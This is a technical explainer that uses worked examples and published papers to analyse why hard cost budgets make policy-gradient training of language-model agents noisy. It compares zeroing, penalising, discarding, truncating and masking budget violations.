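# Why hard budget limits make policy-gradient training of agents noisy and ill-conditioned

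## Training an agent under a hard budget

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train language models as agents, which work on a task over many steps by writing code, searching the web or calling other software. Each step counts against a hard budget, which caps a single task at, say, fifty cents or thirty steps. An answer that goes over the budget scores zero.

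*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a financial analyst whose agent follows hundreds of stocks a day under a spending limit for each one. Web search is almost free but noisy, so the agent may have to repeat it. One call to a premium data service can use up most of the limit. Strong models still often overspent through retries and fruitless exploration, even when Liu and colleagues gave them a budget and reported their spending after every tool call.

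Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* that putting the budget into the training score works badly, because the gradient estimates that steer training become noisy and unstable. They support this with a few definitions and a short derivation.

### Policies, trajectories and costs

An agent's policy is the probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ from which it picks its next action $a_t$, given the history $h_t$ of everything it has seen and done so far. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$, which in a language model are the network's weights. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one complete attempt at a task. The return $R(\tau)$ is the number used to score that attempt in training. For most agent tasks, the return can be based only on whether the attempt worked, $S(\tau) = 1$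 or $0$, which is known only at the end.

Each action also has a cost $c_t \ge 0$, and the trajectory's total cost is $C(\tau) = \sum_t c_t$. Given a budget $B$, a trajectory is feasible if $C(\tau) \le B$, and otherwise the agent has overspent. A feasible success is a feasible trajectory that solves the task. The remaining budget at step $t$ is $b_t = B - \sum_{i<t} c_i$.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, train agents on budgets measured in steps, tool calls, or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). They include the total and remaining budget in the text that the agent reads at every turn, so the policy can act differently with two calls left than with ten.

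### The policy gradient

Training looks for the $\theta$ that maximises the expected return, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$, where $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the agent produces trajectory $\tau$. Nobody can enumerate all trajectories, so the algorithm needs a form of the gradient that it can estimate from samples. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, derive one from the rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$:

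$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,s(\tau)\big].$$

The vector $s(\tau) = \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$ is the score of the trajectory, the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make that trajectory more likely. $P_\theta(\tau)$ is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. This leaves $s(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, which is easy to compute. The return is a number that multiplies the score and is never differentiated.

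The score-function estimator samples $N$ trajectories, multiplies each one's return by its score, and averages the results. Ronald Williams published it for reinforcement learning in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true gradient, provided the order of differentiation and summation can be swapped. Mohamed and colleagues list the conditions for the swap and note that they usually hold in machine learning. A single estimate can still be far from the true gradient. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the estimator is very general and handles discrete choices, but can have high variance.

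The standard way to reduce that variance is to subtract a baseline $\beta$ from the return. The score $s$ averages zero, since $\sum_\tau P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta = \nabla \sum_\tau P_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$, so $\mathbb{E}[(R - \beta)\,s]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[R\,s]$ for every constant $\beta$. The difference $R - \beta$ is called the advantage. If returns are either zero or one, failures contribute nothing to the estimate without a baseline. With a baseline between zero and one, successes push the probabilities of their actions up and failures push theirs down.

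A natural choice for $\beta$ is the current policy's expected return on the task. Older methods train a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, avoids the second network by sampling several attempts at the same task and using their mean return as the baseline. In a group of eight with one success, the mean is 1/8, so the success has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has −1/8. GRPO then divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.33, which gives 2.65 and −0.38. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. Lamb and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

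Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that including an attempt's own return in the group mean changes only the step size, so the mean is still a harmless baseline. With $G$ attempts, using the mean of the other $G-1$ instead gives the same update multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. They also prove, for the version without division by the standard deviation, that as the group grows, the error of the estimate approaches that of an ideal estimator that uses the true expected return.

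### The hard objective and the soft one

Write $\mathbf{1}\{C \le B\}$ for a quantity that is one when the trajectory is feasible and zero when it is not. The two objectives that Zhang and colleagues compare are then

$$J_{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{E}\big[S \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C \le B\}\big], \qquad J_{\text{soft}} = \mathbb{E}\big[S - \lambda C\big].$$

The return in the hard objective is the gate reward, which equals the task reward if the trajectory is feasible and zero otherwise. For a task that the agent either solves or fails, $J_{\text{hard}}$ is the probability of a feasible success. Lamb and colleagues use the same reward. Liu and colleagues do too, but they replace $S$ with a graded answer quality between zero and one.

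The soft objective replaces the budget with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of cost. Raising $\lambda$ moves the best policy towards cheaper and less successful behaviour. The two returns differ most at the budget limit. If a successful attempt costs one cent too much, its hard return falls from one to zero, while its soft return falls by $\lambda$ times one cent. The hard return is also zero for every failure, however much it cost, whereas the soft return is higher for a cheap failure than for an expensive one.

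### A twenty-step example

A simple example is an agent that always works for 20 steps. At each step it calls an expensive model with probability $p$ and otherwise uses a free one. If it makes $n$ expensive calls, it solves the task with probability $n/20$. The budget is 5 expensive calls. This simplifies the problem that Zhang and colleagues study, in which a small router model chooses between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini at each of roughly 20 steps.

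The policy has one parameter, the log-odds $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A particular sequence with $n$ calls has probability $p^n(1-p)^{20-n}$, and whether the attempt then succeeds depends on $n$ alone, so that factor does not involve $\theta$. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to $\theta$ gives the score:

$$s = n(1-p) - (20-n)\,p = n - 20p.$$

The score is therefore the number of calls the agent made minus the number it makes on average. At $p = 0.5$ the average is 10, so a trajectory with 4 calls has a score of −6. If that trajectory succeeds, the update lowers $p$.

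The binomial distribution gives everything else exactly:

| Call probability $p$ | Average calls | Feasible trajectories | Success at any cost | Feasible success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.1% | 50% | 0.48% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 62% | 25% | 11.6% |
| 0.19 | 3.8 | 84% | 19% | 13.6% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 99% | 10% | 9.6% |

The hard objective, in the last column, peaks near $p = 0.19$, where the agent trades some success for a better chance of staying within the budget. At $p = 0.5$, only about one trajectory in 208 succeeds within the budget. The soft objective is $p - 20\lambda p = p(1 - 20\lambda)$, a straight line in $p$. Maximizing it drives $p$ to one if $\lambda$ is below 1/20 and to zero if $\lambda$ is above it, so in this small problem no value of $\lambda$ leads to the best policy under the budget.

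Zhou and colleagues show that the group mean is asymptotically the best baseline that depends only on the task, but they assume that the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the return. That assumption is doubtful in this example because both quantities depend on the number of calls. At $p = 0.5$, a typical score lies within about 2.2 of zero, while the feasible successes have scores between −5 and −9.

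### A limit on every trajectory and a limit on the average

Much of the theory of constrained reinforcement learning concerns a weaker limit. As Lamb and colleagues note, constrained Markov decision processes, the field's standard model, typically bound the expected cost. In the example, a limit of 5 calls on average allows any $p$ up to 0.25, and the best choice is 0.25 because the success rate, ignoring the budget, equals $p$. That policy meets the average limit exactly but exceeds 5 calls on 38% of its trajectories, since shorter trajectories offset longer ones. Similarly, if training pools the limits of tasks with different budgets, a policy can exceed the tight budgets and compensate by using less of the generous ones.

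McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the strict version, in which the running cost may never exceed the budget in any run. When costs cannot be negative, the running total never falls, so this condition is the same as a cap on the final total. They give the example of fuel, since "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". They prove that policies that are optimal under an average limit can violate the strict one by an arbitrary amount. Tightening the average limit until the runs comply can also produce a policy that is arbitrarily far from the best. The last row of the table is a mild case, where at $p = 0.1$ nearly every trajectory is feasible but the agent solves fewer than one task in ten.

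One intermediate form is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of overspending to stay below a chosen level. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) puts this and several other constraints into a single framework. A gate reward sets no such level. It withholds credit from a trajectory that overspends but otherwise leaves the agent free to overspend.

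Under a strict limit, the policy also needs the cost so far as an input. McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy without it can be arbitrarily bad, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. Such a policy can't adjust its actions to the remaining budget, so it has to play safe or risk a violation. The agent in the example has this limitation because it uses the same $p$ at every step. With the best $p$ it succeeds within the budget 13.6% of the time, while an agent that counted its calls and made exactly five would do so 25% of the time. Better gradient estimates would not close that gap. The usual fix is to include the remaining budget in the policy's input, as *Saute RL* (2022) does for safety limits and Lamb and colleagues do in text for language models.

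### The case against training on the hard objective

Zhang and colleagues train their router on a soft objective and enforce the hard cap only when the router is in use, by removing the expensive model once the remaining budget can no longer cover it. They explain in an appendix why they don't train on the hard objective directly.

Hard budgets make policy gradients noisy mainly because they make useful trajectories scarce. Under the gate reward, a trajectory carries a signal only if it is both successful and feasible, meaning within budget. Success is already rare in long tasks, and feasible success is rarer still. Zhang and colleagues conclude that policy-gradient estimators become "ill-conditioned", by which they mean here that the variance rises sharply as feasible successes become less likely. They also argue that because trajectories just below and just above the budget have radically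 different returns, rare "near-boundary" events come to dominate the estimates, and training either becomes unstable or makes little progress.

They support the claim about feasibility with a count. If only expensive calls use up the budget, and it allows $K$ of them in $T$ steps, the number of feasible sequences is $\sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{T}{k}$. With 20 steps and 5 calls, 21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences are feasible. Allowing a sixth call adds 38,760 more, which illustrates their remark that the feasible set can change abruptly with the budget. The count alone is a poor guide to how often training samples a feasible trajectory, because that depends on the current policy, which changes during training. If the agent makes an expensive call with independent probability $p$ at each step, the chance of a feasible sequence is 2.1% at $p = 0.5$, where all sequences are equally likely,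 but 62% at $p = 0.25$.

Zhang and colleagues also note in the appendix that the best action depends on the remaining budget, so a learner that cannot see it, or that seldom explores situations with little left, has trouble learning when an expensive call is worth making. They expect trouble from Lagrangian methods too, which adjust the price $\lambda$ during training. The price may rise before the agent has learned to succeed, and the agent then settles on the cheap model and stops producing the expensive successes it would need to learn from. They conclude that direct training is "substantially less stable and sample-efficient" than soft training with the cap enforced afterwards.

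Liu and colleagues define the same gate reward and also decide against training on it, because free-form tool calls make the action space enormous and because tools and prices change after training ends. Both reasons are unrelated to the reward's jump at the budget.

The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper gives a verbal argument. It states the objective and counts the feasible sequences but derives no formula for the variance. The paper reports no training runs on the hard objective, and its experiments with hard caps test routers trained with soft penalties.

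## What zeroing, cutting off, discarding and masking each optimise

Developers can enforce a budget during training by giving overspending trajectories a return of zero or less, stopping them at the limit, leaving them out of the update, or barring the agent from actions that would exceed the budget. Zhang and colleagues treat most of these methods alike in their appendix, saying that any attempt to "reject, truncate, or mask" violations produces a discontinuous objective. But the methods optimise different things, and one of them can train an agent to overspend more.

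### Zeroing the return

Let $F$ be the event that a trajectory is feasible. The gate objective is then $P(F)\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid F]$, the chance of staying within the budget times the success rate among the trajectories that do. The policy affects both factors, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla J_{\text{hard}} = \underbrace{P(F)\,\nabla \mathbb{E}[S \mid F]}_{\text{success term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[S \mid F]\,\nabla P(F)}_{\text{feasibility term}}.$$

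The success term makes the agent better at the task when it stays within the budget, and the feasibility term makes it stay within the budget more often.

The success and feasibility terms can have opposite signs. In the twenty-step example at $p = 0.5$, 2.1% of trajectories are feasible and 23% of those succeed. The success term is +0.0004, which raises $p$, because feasible trajectories succeed more often when they contain a larger number of expensive calls. The feasibility term is −0.0257, about 62 times as large, and lowers $p$. The gradient therefore mostly trains the agent to make fewer expensive calls. As $p$ falls, the terms get closer in size, and they cancel near $p = 0.19$, where the gate objective peaks.

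The feasibility term is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[S \mid F]$, so an agent that never succeeds within the budget gets no push towards spending less.

### A fixed negative return

Lamb and colleagues also test a version in which every overspending trajectory gets a return of −1, whether or not it solved the task. They credit it to the developers of Kimi K3, a 2026 model that learned several levels of effort from step-shaped rewards. With a general penalty $\kappa$ in place of 1, the gradient is

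$$P(F)\,\nabla \mathbb{E}[S \mid F] + \big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid F] + \kappa\big)\,\nabla P(F).$$

The penalty only adds weight to the feasibility term. In the example at $p = 0.5$, a penalty of 1 raises that weight from 0.23 to 1.23. The penalty therefore pushes the agent towards feasibility even if the agent never succeeds.

Adding a constant to every return leaves the gradient unchanged, so this scheme is equivalent to giving one point for staying within the budget and another for also solving the task. An agent that gives up immediately earns half the maximum. In the example, the best $p$ drops from 0.19 to about 0.11, where 98% of trajectories are feasible but feasible successes fall from 13.6% to 10.4%. Lamb and colleagues see a similar trade-off in their experiments, where this reward generally gives the highest compliance but tends to reduce success within the budget.

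### Discarding overspenders

A developer can also remove overspending trajectories from the loss and update only on the rest. The effect depends on the baseline. Write $\mathbf{1}_F$ for a quantity that is one on feasible trajectories and zero on the others. Since $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_F\,s] = \nabla P(F)$, the expected update with a baseline $\beta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_F\,(S - \beta)\,s\big] = P(F)\,\nabla \mathbb{E}[S \mid F] + \big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid F] - \beta\big)\,\nabla P(F).$$

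With no baseline, this is exactly the gate gradient. Overspenders had a return of zero and contributed nothing anyway, so discarding them changes nothing.

If the baseline is the mean return of the remaining trajectories, it estimates $\mathbb{E}[S \mid F]$ and the feasibility term disappears, leaving $\nabla \mathbb{E}[S \mid F]$ scaled by how many trajectories remain. Training then improves the success rate among feasible trajectories but doesn't teach the agent to produce more of them. Resampling until every trajectory in the group is feasible has the same effect.

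In the twenty-step example, the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[S \mid F]$ with respect to $\theta$ is the variance of the number of calls among feasible trajectories, divided by 20. This is always positive, so training raises $p$ from any starting point. An agent that already overspends 98% of the time learns to make expensive calls even more often. At $p = 0.9$, only about one trajectory in 100 billion would be feasible, so training would run out of usable samples long before $p$ got that high. As $p$ rose, the success rate among the trajectories that training keeps would rise towards 25%, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady improvement.

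A compromise is to compute the baseline from the whole group, counting trajectories that overspend as zero, and then remove those trajectories from the loss. This baseline equals $P(F)\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid F]$, which leaves a fraction $1 - P(F)$ of the feasibility term. The incentive to stay within budget is therefore nearly at full strength when most trajectories overspend, and it weakens as the agent improves. In the example, training settles near $p = 0.24$, where a third of trajectories still overspend.

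Most published tests of discarding concern a cap on response length. *DAPO*, a 2025 paper by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, argues that penalising a response for hitting the cap can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model for mathematical reasoning, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36% when they left such responses out of the loss. They then added a penalty that grows gradually with length.

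He, Liu and colleagues tested both choices of baseline in their 2025 *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. One version left cut-off responses out of both the loss and the group mean, and the other left them out of the loss only. Neither gave better accuracy than ordinary training when the model later had a longer limit of 32,000 tokens, and the final recipe did not use masking.

In 2025, Luo, Jain and colleagues applied the idea to DeepSWE, a multi-step coding agent. They drop every trajectory that runs out of context, steps or time, even if its code passes the tests. They reason that an agent may stumble on a correct fix without recognising it, then continue aimlessly until it reaches the limit. Rewarding that trajectory would reinforce the aimless steps too. They report that the filter prevents or delays training collapse.

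These results are weak evidence about budgets because a length cap often exists only to save compute during training, and the model may be allowed to write more when people use it. Ignoring responses that hit the cap makes sense in that case. But if the limit is the user's actual budget, discarding those responses removes the part of the gradient that would have taught the agent to stay within it.

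### Cutting trajectories off

Truncation stops the trajectory at the budget and scores what the agent has done by then. In Lamb and colleagues' version, the environment halts before executing any action that would exceed the budget.

If unfinished work counts as failure, truncation has the same objective as the gate, because a trajectory that would exceed the budget gets zero return either way. The gradient is also the same on average, even though the gate lets the agent continue past the limit. Once the agent has exceeded the budget, its return is zero whatever it does next, so its advantage is fixed. The scores of its later actions average to zero, even after they are multiplied by this fixed advantage. Those actions therefore add noise to the update without changing its average.

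Lamb and colleagues find that the gate does better than truncation overall, and suggest that a learning signal on the actions beyond the budget helps. The calculation above is evidence against this explanation, at least for a plain policy-gradient update on fresh samples. But practical algorithms reuse samples and clip large updates, which can make the cancellation inexact.

A more likely difference is in how the two methods treat the action that breaks the budget. They have the same gradient only if the update under truncation includes that action, and Lamb and colleagues define the trajectory as ending just before it. Leaving the action out is harmless with a step budget, since every possible action uses one step and would have crossed the limit. With a budget on tool calls, however, the agent could have chosen an action without a call. Leaving the call that exceeds the budget out of the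 loss then removes the negative advantage from the choice that caused the failure.

Truncation also hides information from the developer. It forces every training trajectory to stay within the budget, so, as Lamb and colleagues note, compliance during training is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop by itself. The developer can't tell from the logs whether a truncated agent was one step from finishing or would have looped forever. With no overspend to measure, the developer also can't use penalties that depend on its size.

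The objective changes if the environment gives credit for the state of the work at the cutoff. An agent that has solved the task but keeps going can then collect the full reward, whereas the gate would give it nothing. Suppose the environment in the example stops the agent at its sixth expensive call and judges the work from the first five. The best policy is then to make expensive calls as fast as possible until the environment stops the agent. This policy succeeds 25% of the time with the cutoff, but always overspends without it.

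Something like this may happen in practice. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) compares training methods on simulated robots that must collect reward while keeping their total safety cost below 25. One method ends an episode as soon as the cost exceeds the limit. In five of the sixteen navigation tasks, its mean cost is between 25.2 and 25.9 and varies very little between training runs. This suggests that almost every episode in those tasks reached the cutoff.

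### Masking actions

An action mask removes unaffordable actions before the agent chooses. If $m(a, b_t)$ is one when action $a$ fits the remaining budget and zero otherwise, the agent samples from

$$\pi'_\theta(a \mid h_t) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\,m(a, b_t)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a' \mid h_t)\,m(a', b_t)}.$$

Huang and Ontañón prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) that training with such a mask gives a valid policy gradient. The mask depends on the situation but not on $\theta$, so $\pi'_\theta$ is a policy with a well-defined gradient. Training with the standard estimator therefore optimises the masked policy's expected return. The feasibility term is gone, and the agent no longer needs it because every trajectory is feasible.

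The score must also be computed from $\pi'_\theta$. Once the agent in the example has used its five expensive calls, every later step is a forced free call, so its correct score is zero. Computing the score from the original policy would instead give $-p$ at each of these steps, and successful trajectories would then push $p$ down for choices the agent never made. Huang and Ontañón tested this mistake in a simple strategy game and found that it made training less stable.

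Masking also requires knowing in advance how much of the budget an action will use. That is easy if the agent chooses between two models and the budget limits the number of calls to the expensive one. It is harder for a language model with a token budget. Lamb and colleagues treat the whole message the model writes in a turn as one action, so its token count is known only after the model has written it.

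Zhang and colleagues apply their mask only after training. In their tests, it guarantees that the agent stays within the limit because the budget counts only calls to the expensive model. If cheap calls also counted, the agent could still overspend on those.

A policy trained without the mask but used with it has been optimised for a different problem. The table shows the effect in the twenty-step example. Its middle columns describe a policy run without any restriction, and the last column adds a mask that blocks the sixth expensive call.

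| Treatment of overspending in training | Resulting $p$ | Feasible trajectories | Feasible success | Success with a mask in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero return | 0.19 | 84% | 13.6% | 17.7% |
| Return of −1 | 0.11 | 98% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| Discarded, baseline from whole group | 0.24 | 66% | 12.2% | 20.7% |
| Discarded, baseline from feasible trajectories | towards 1 | towards 0% | towards 0% | towards 25% |
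| Action mask | towards 1 | towards 0% | towards 0% | towards 25% |

The gate-trained policy is too cautious once a mask enforces the limit, because it still holds back calls to avoid a penalty that can no longer occur. Discarding, the most harmful method without a mask, gives the same result as masked training when a mask is applied. Both look better in this example than they should, because it makes no difference which steps get the expensive calls. In a real task, an agent that uses its whole budget at the start may have nothing left for a difficult step later.

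Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show the mismatch in trained routers. They compare routers trained with a low and a high penalty on cost, each under limits of 5, 10 and 15 expensive calls. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the high-penalty router does better with 5 calls, solving 54.2% of tasks against 48.0%. With 15 calls, the low-penalty router does better, solving 60.0% against 55.5%, while the high-penalty router uses only 55% of its allowance. Both routers' instructions included the remaining budget when they were in use, but neither had been trained to adjust to it. The same reversal occurs on the paper's other two benchmarks.

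With a limit of 5 calls on ALFWorld, the low-price router does slightly worse than a rule that uses the expensive model until the calls run out. That rule, which is the policy with $p = 1$ and a mask, solves 49.5% of tasks. With the same limit, the high-price router beats the rule on all three benchmarks, so choosing when to call the expensive model can improve results.

### Sauté RL

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) shows the agent its remaining budget and penalises it for overspending. The method is built into the environment, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm without changes to the algorithm. Once the budget runs out, the environment replaces the normal reward at every step with a fixed penalty $n$. Overspending early is therefore worse than overspending late, because the penalty applies to more steps, but the size of the overspend makes no difference.

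With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected cost must respect the limit on every trajectory. Sootla and colleagues prove that as the penalty $n$ grows, the best achievable value converges to the value of this strict problem. Training requires a finite $n$, so in practice the method approximates the strict problem.

Sootla and colleagues test the penalty and the remaining budget in the agent's observations separately on a simulated double pendulum. Without the penalty, the agent behaves much like one with no safety limit. Without the remaining budget in its observations, it stays well below the limit but performs much worse on the task, apparently because it can't tell how much of the budget is left. On a simpler pendulum, removing the budget from the observations does little harm. They explain that test runs there start from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget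 follows a similar course each time and the agent hardly needs to see it. Testing on easy or uniform tasks could therefore understate how much this information matters.

The size of the penalty, $n$, matters less than one might expect. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduces the number of violations. At 10,000 and 100,000 a few more outliers appear, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems, since the ordinary cost of a step is between zero and one.

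Moghimi and Ávila Pires criticise the flat penalty because it treats all violations as equally bad, so the agent may learn little about how to reduce them. They retested Sauté RL with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on 22 simulated robot tasks, with five training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes per run.

Sauté RL is meant to keep every trajectory below the limit, but in six of the sixteen navigation tasks even its mean cost exceeded the limit of 25, reaching 40 in one of them. Ending episodes at the limit gave higher reward than Sauté RL in thirteen of the sixteen tasks. Sauté RL did better in all six tasks where a robot has to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and its mean cost there stayed below 21.

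The flat penalty alone can't explain the poor navigation results, because ending an episode at the limit also treats small and large violations the same. The large negative rewards in Sauté RL may be harder to learn from than the loss of future reward from ending an episode, but the retest doesn't isolate their effect.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires' method, which penalises the expected amount of overspending, earned far more reward than Sauté RL on the navigation tasks, scoring 25.4 against 6.2 on PointGoal1. Much of that lead comes from the underlying learning algorithm. A stripped-down version that limits only the average cost and doesn't take the budget as an input scored 28.5 on the same task. However, its mean cost was slightly over the limit, and it overspent in 38.5% of episodes, compared with 7.7% for the full method.

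## Why the gradient estimate gets noisier as feasible successes get rarer

Under the gate reward, only feasible successes have a nonzero return. Let $q$ be the probability that the current policy produces one. If $q$ is 1 in 200, about 199 of every 200 trajectories contribute nothing to the plain score-function estimate, so the update depends entirely on the remaining one.

### A lower bound on the noise

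Let $A$ be the event of a feasible success, and let $\mu = \mathbb{E}[s \mid A]$ be the average score of the trajectories that achieve it. The estimate from a single trajectory is $\hat g = \mathbf{1}_A\,s$. Its average is the true gradient, $g = q\mu$. Its mean squared length is $q\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2 \mid A]$. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this is at least $q\|\mu\|^2 = \|g\|^2/q$. Therefore

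$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g) = \mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 - \|g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1-q}{q}\,\|g\|^2.$$

Dividing the variance by $\|g\|^2$ gives the relative variance, which is at least $(1-q)/q$. Averaging $N$ independent trajectories divides the relative variance by $N$, so the noise is as large as the gradient itself when $N$ equals the relative variance of one sample. This $N$ is a convenient measure of difficulty, and for small $q$ it grows at least as fast as $1/q$.

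The bound is exact only if all feasible successes have the same score. Otherwise, the relative variance plus one equals $1/q$ times $\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2 \mid A]/\|\mu\|^2$, and this ratio grows as the successes' scores point in more varied directions. In a language model with billions of parameters, two successful attempts can contain quite different text and have very different scores, so the relative variance may be far above the bound.

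In *SPEED-RL*, a paper on choosing training problems of suitable difficulty, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) bound how much one update improves the expected return. For a smooth objective and a fixed step size, they prove that the improvement is at least $\frac12\|g\|^2(1 - v)$, where $g$ is the true gradient and $v$ is the relative variance of its estimate. The guarantee disappears once $v$ exceeds one, but a smaller step restores it. With the best step size, the guaranteed improvement is $\frac12\|g\|^2/(1+v)$. So noise slows training, but there is no noise level at which learning has to stop.

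### Absolute and relative variance

Zhang and colleagues claim in the routing paper that variance rises sharply as feasible successes become rarer, which is correct for relative variance but often wrong for absolute variance. The absolute variance is at most $q$ times the mean squared score of the feasible successes, so it goes to zero with $q$ as long as the scores stay bounded. The relative variance rises because the squared length of the gradient shrinks faster than the absolute variance.

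The twenty-step example shows this. The last column gives the number of trajectories at which the noise equals the gradient.

| Call probability $p$ | Feasible success $q$ | Size of gradient | Variance of one sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.180 | 32 |
| 0.19 | 0.136 | 0.006 | 0.158 | about 4,200 |
| 0.25 | 0.116 | 0.102 | 0.185 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 0.0048 | 0.025 | 0.134 | 209 |
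| 0.75 | 0.0000009 | 0.000009 | 0.000095 | about 1.1 million |

As $p$ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the probability of a feasible success falls by a factor of 24. The absolute variance falls from 0.185 to 0.134, but the squared gradient falls about sixteenfold, so the number of samples needed rises from 18 to 209. At $p = 0.75$ the absolute variance is tiny, and a developer who monitored only the variance would wrongly think the estimates were excellent.

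At $p = 0.5$ the bound is 207, almost the exact value, because nearly all feasible successes make four or five calls and so have similar scores. At $p = 0.25$ the bound is 7.6, less than half the exact value.

Relative variance is very high in the row for $p = 0.19$, even though feasible successes are most common there. The gate objective peaks at about 0.186, where the gradient is zero but individual trajectories still have nonzero scores. Relative variance therefore goes to infinity at the peak, as it does at any optimum where samples still vary. This does little harm, since there is almost nothing left to learn, but comparing two objectives by relative variance is only informative at policies well away from both optima.

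*R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025), which trains language models to reason with the help of code, describes the same problem as a vanishing signal. When a task is much too hard, the variance of its success-or-failure reward collapses and the policy gradient becomes tiny. The training loss also penalizes moving away from a reference model, and this penalty dominates the update when the policy gradient is small. A model trained on a budget it can almost never meet may therefore drift back towards the reference model without a visible burst of noise.

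### What makes feasible successes rare

Since $q = P(F)\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid F]$, if each factor is 5%, then $q$ is 1 in 400. Success can be very rare even without a spending limit. *SPEED-RL* reports 50 attempts, with no such limit, at each of 1,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO training set. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved 34% of the problems, and one with 7 billion never solved 26%.

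Multiplying the overall success rate by the feasibility rate can give a misleading estimate of $q$, because success and feasibility are rarely independent. At $p = 0.5$ in the example, half of all trajectories succeed and 2.1% are feasible, which would suggest a $q$ of about 1%. The true value is half that, because expensive calls make success more likely. In real agents, higher spending can also go with failure. Zhang and colleagues found many tasks on which the cheap model cost more than the expensive one, typically because the cheap model got stuck in loops or produced long, incorrect reasoning. A dollar budget that mainly stops such attempts removes few successes.

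Longer tasks make the gradient estimate noisier in two ways. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that a trajectory's score is a sum over its steps, so its variance grows with length like a random walk's. They also point out that a reward at the end multiplies every step's term in that sum by the same outcome. Steps that don't affect the outcome therefore still add noise. Suppose the agent in the example also makes 20 irrelevant coin-flip decisions, controlled by a separate parameter. At $p = 0.5$, the number of samples needed rises from 209 to 247.

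The second effect, which can be much larger, is on $q$ itself. If the task has 40 steps and the budget is 10 calls, the agent can still make expensive calls at a quarter of its steps. Yet at $p = 0.5$, the feasible share falls from 2.1% to 0.11%, and $q$ falls from 1 in 208 to 1 in about 3,800. Over more steps, the share of expensive calls stays closer to its average of one half, so a run with only a quarter becomes exponentially rarer. The same effect helps a policy that makes expensive calls at less than a quarter of its steps on average. At $p = 0.19$, the feasible share rises from 84% to 88%.

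The number of feasible action sequences does not depend on the policy. When $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, this number stays the same, but each sequence with five calls becomes 14 times as likely and the one with no calls becomes about 3,300 times as likely. The count is even less useful for token budgets, because texts of up to 1,000 tokens are a tiny fraction of all texts of up to 2,000, yet a model that usually writes 500 tokens will almost always stay within the shorter limit.

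### The gradient of staying safe

Research on safe control ran into the same estimator in another setting. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that must, with high probability, stay inside a safe set of states for a whole episode. They prove that

$$\nabla P(\text{safe throughout}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{safe throughout}\}\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

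Only trajectories that are safe at every step contribute to the average. With ordinary rewards, training can ignore the rewards that came before an action when assigning it credit. Here an early violation gives the whole episode zero weight, so an action's weight depends on the past as well as the future. If "safe" means that the remaining budget is not negative, the formula gives $\nabla P(F)$, the gradient in the feasibility term of the gate objective, and the noise bound applies with $P(F)$ in place of $q$.

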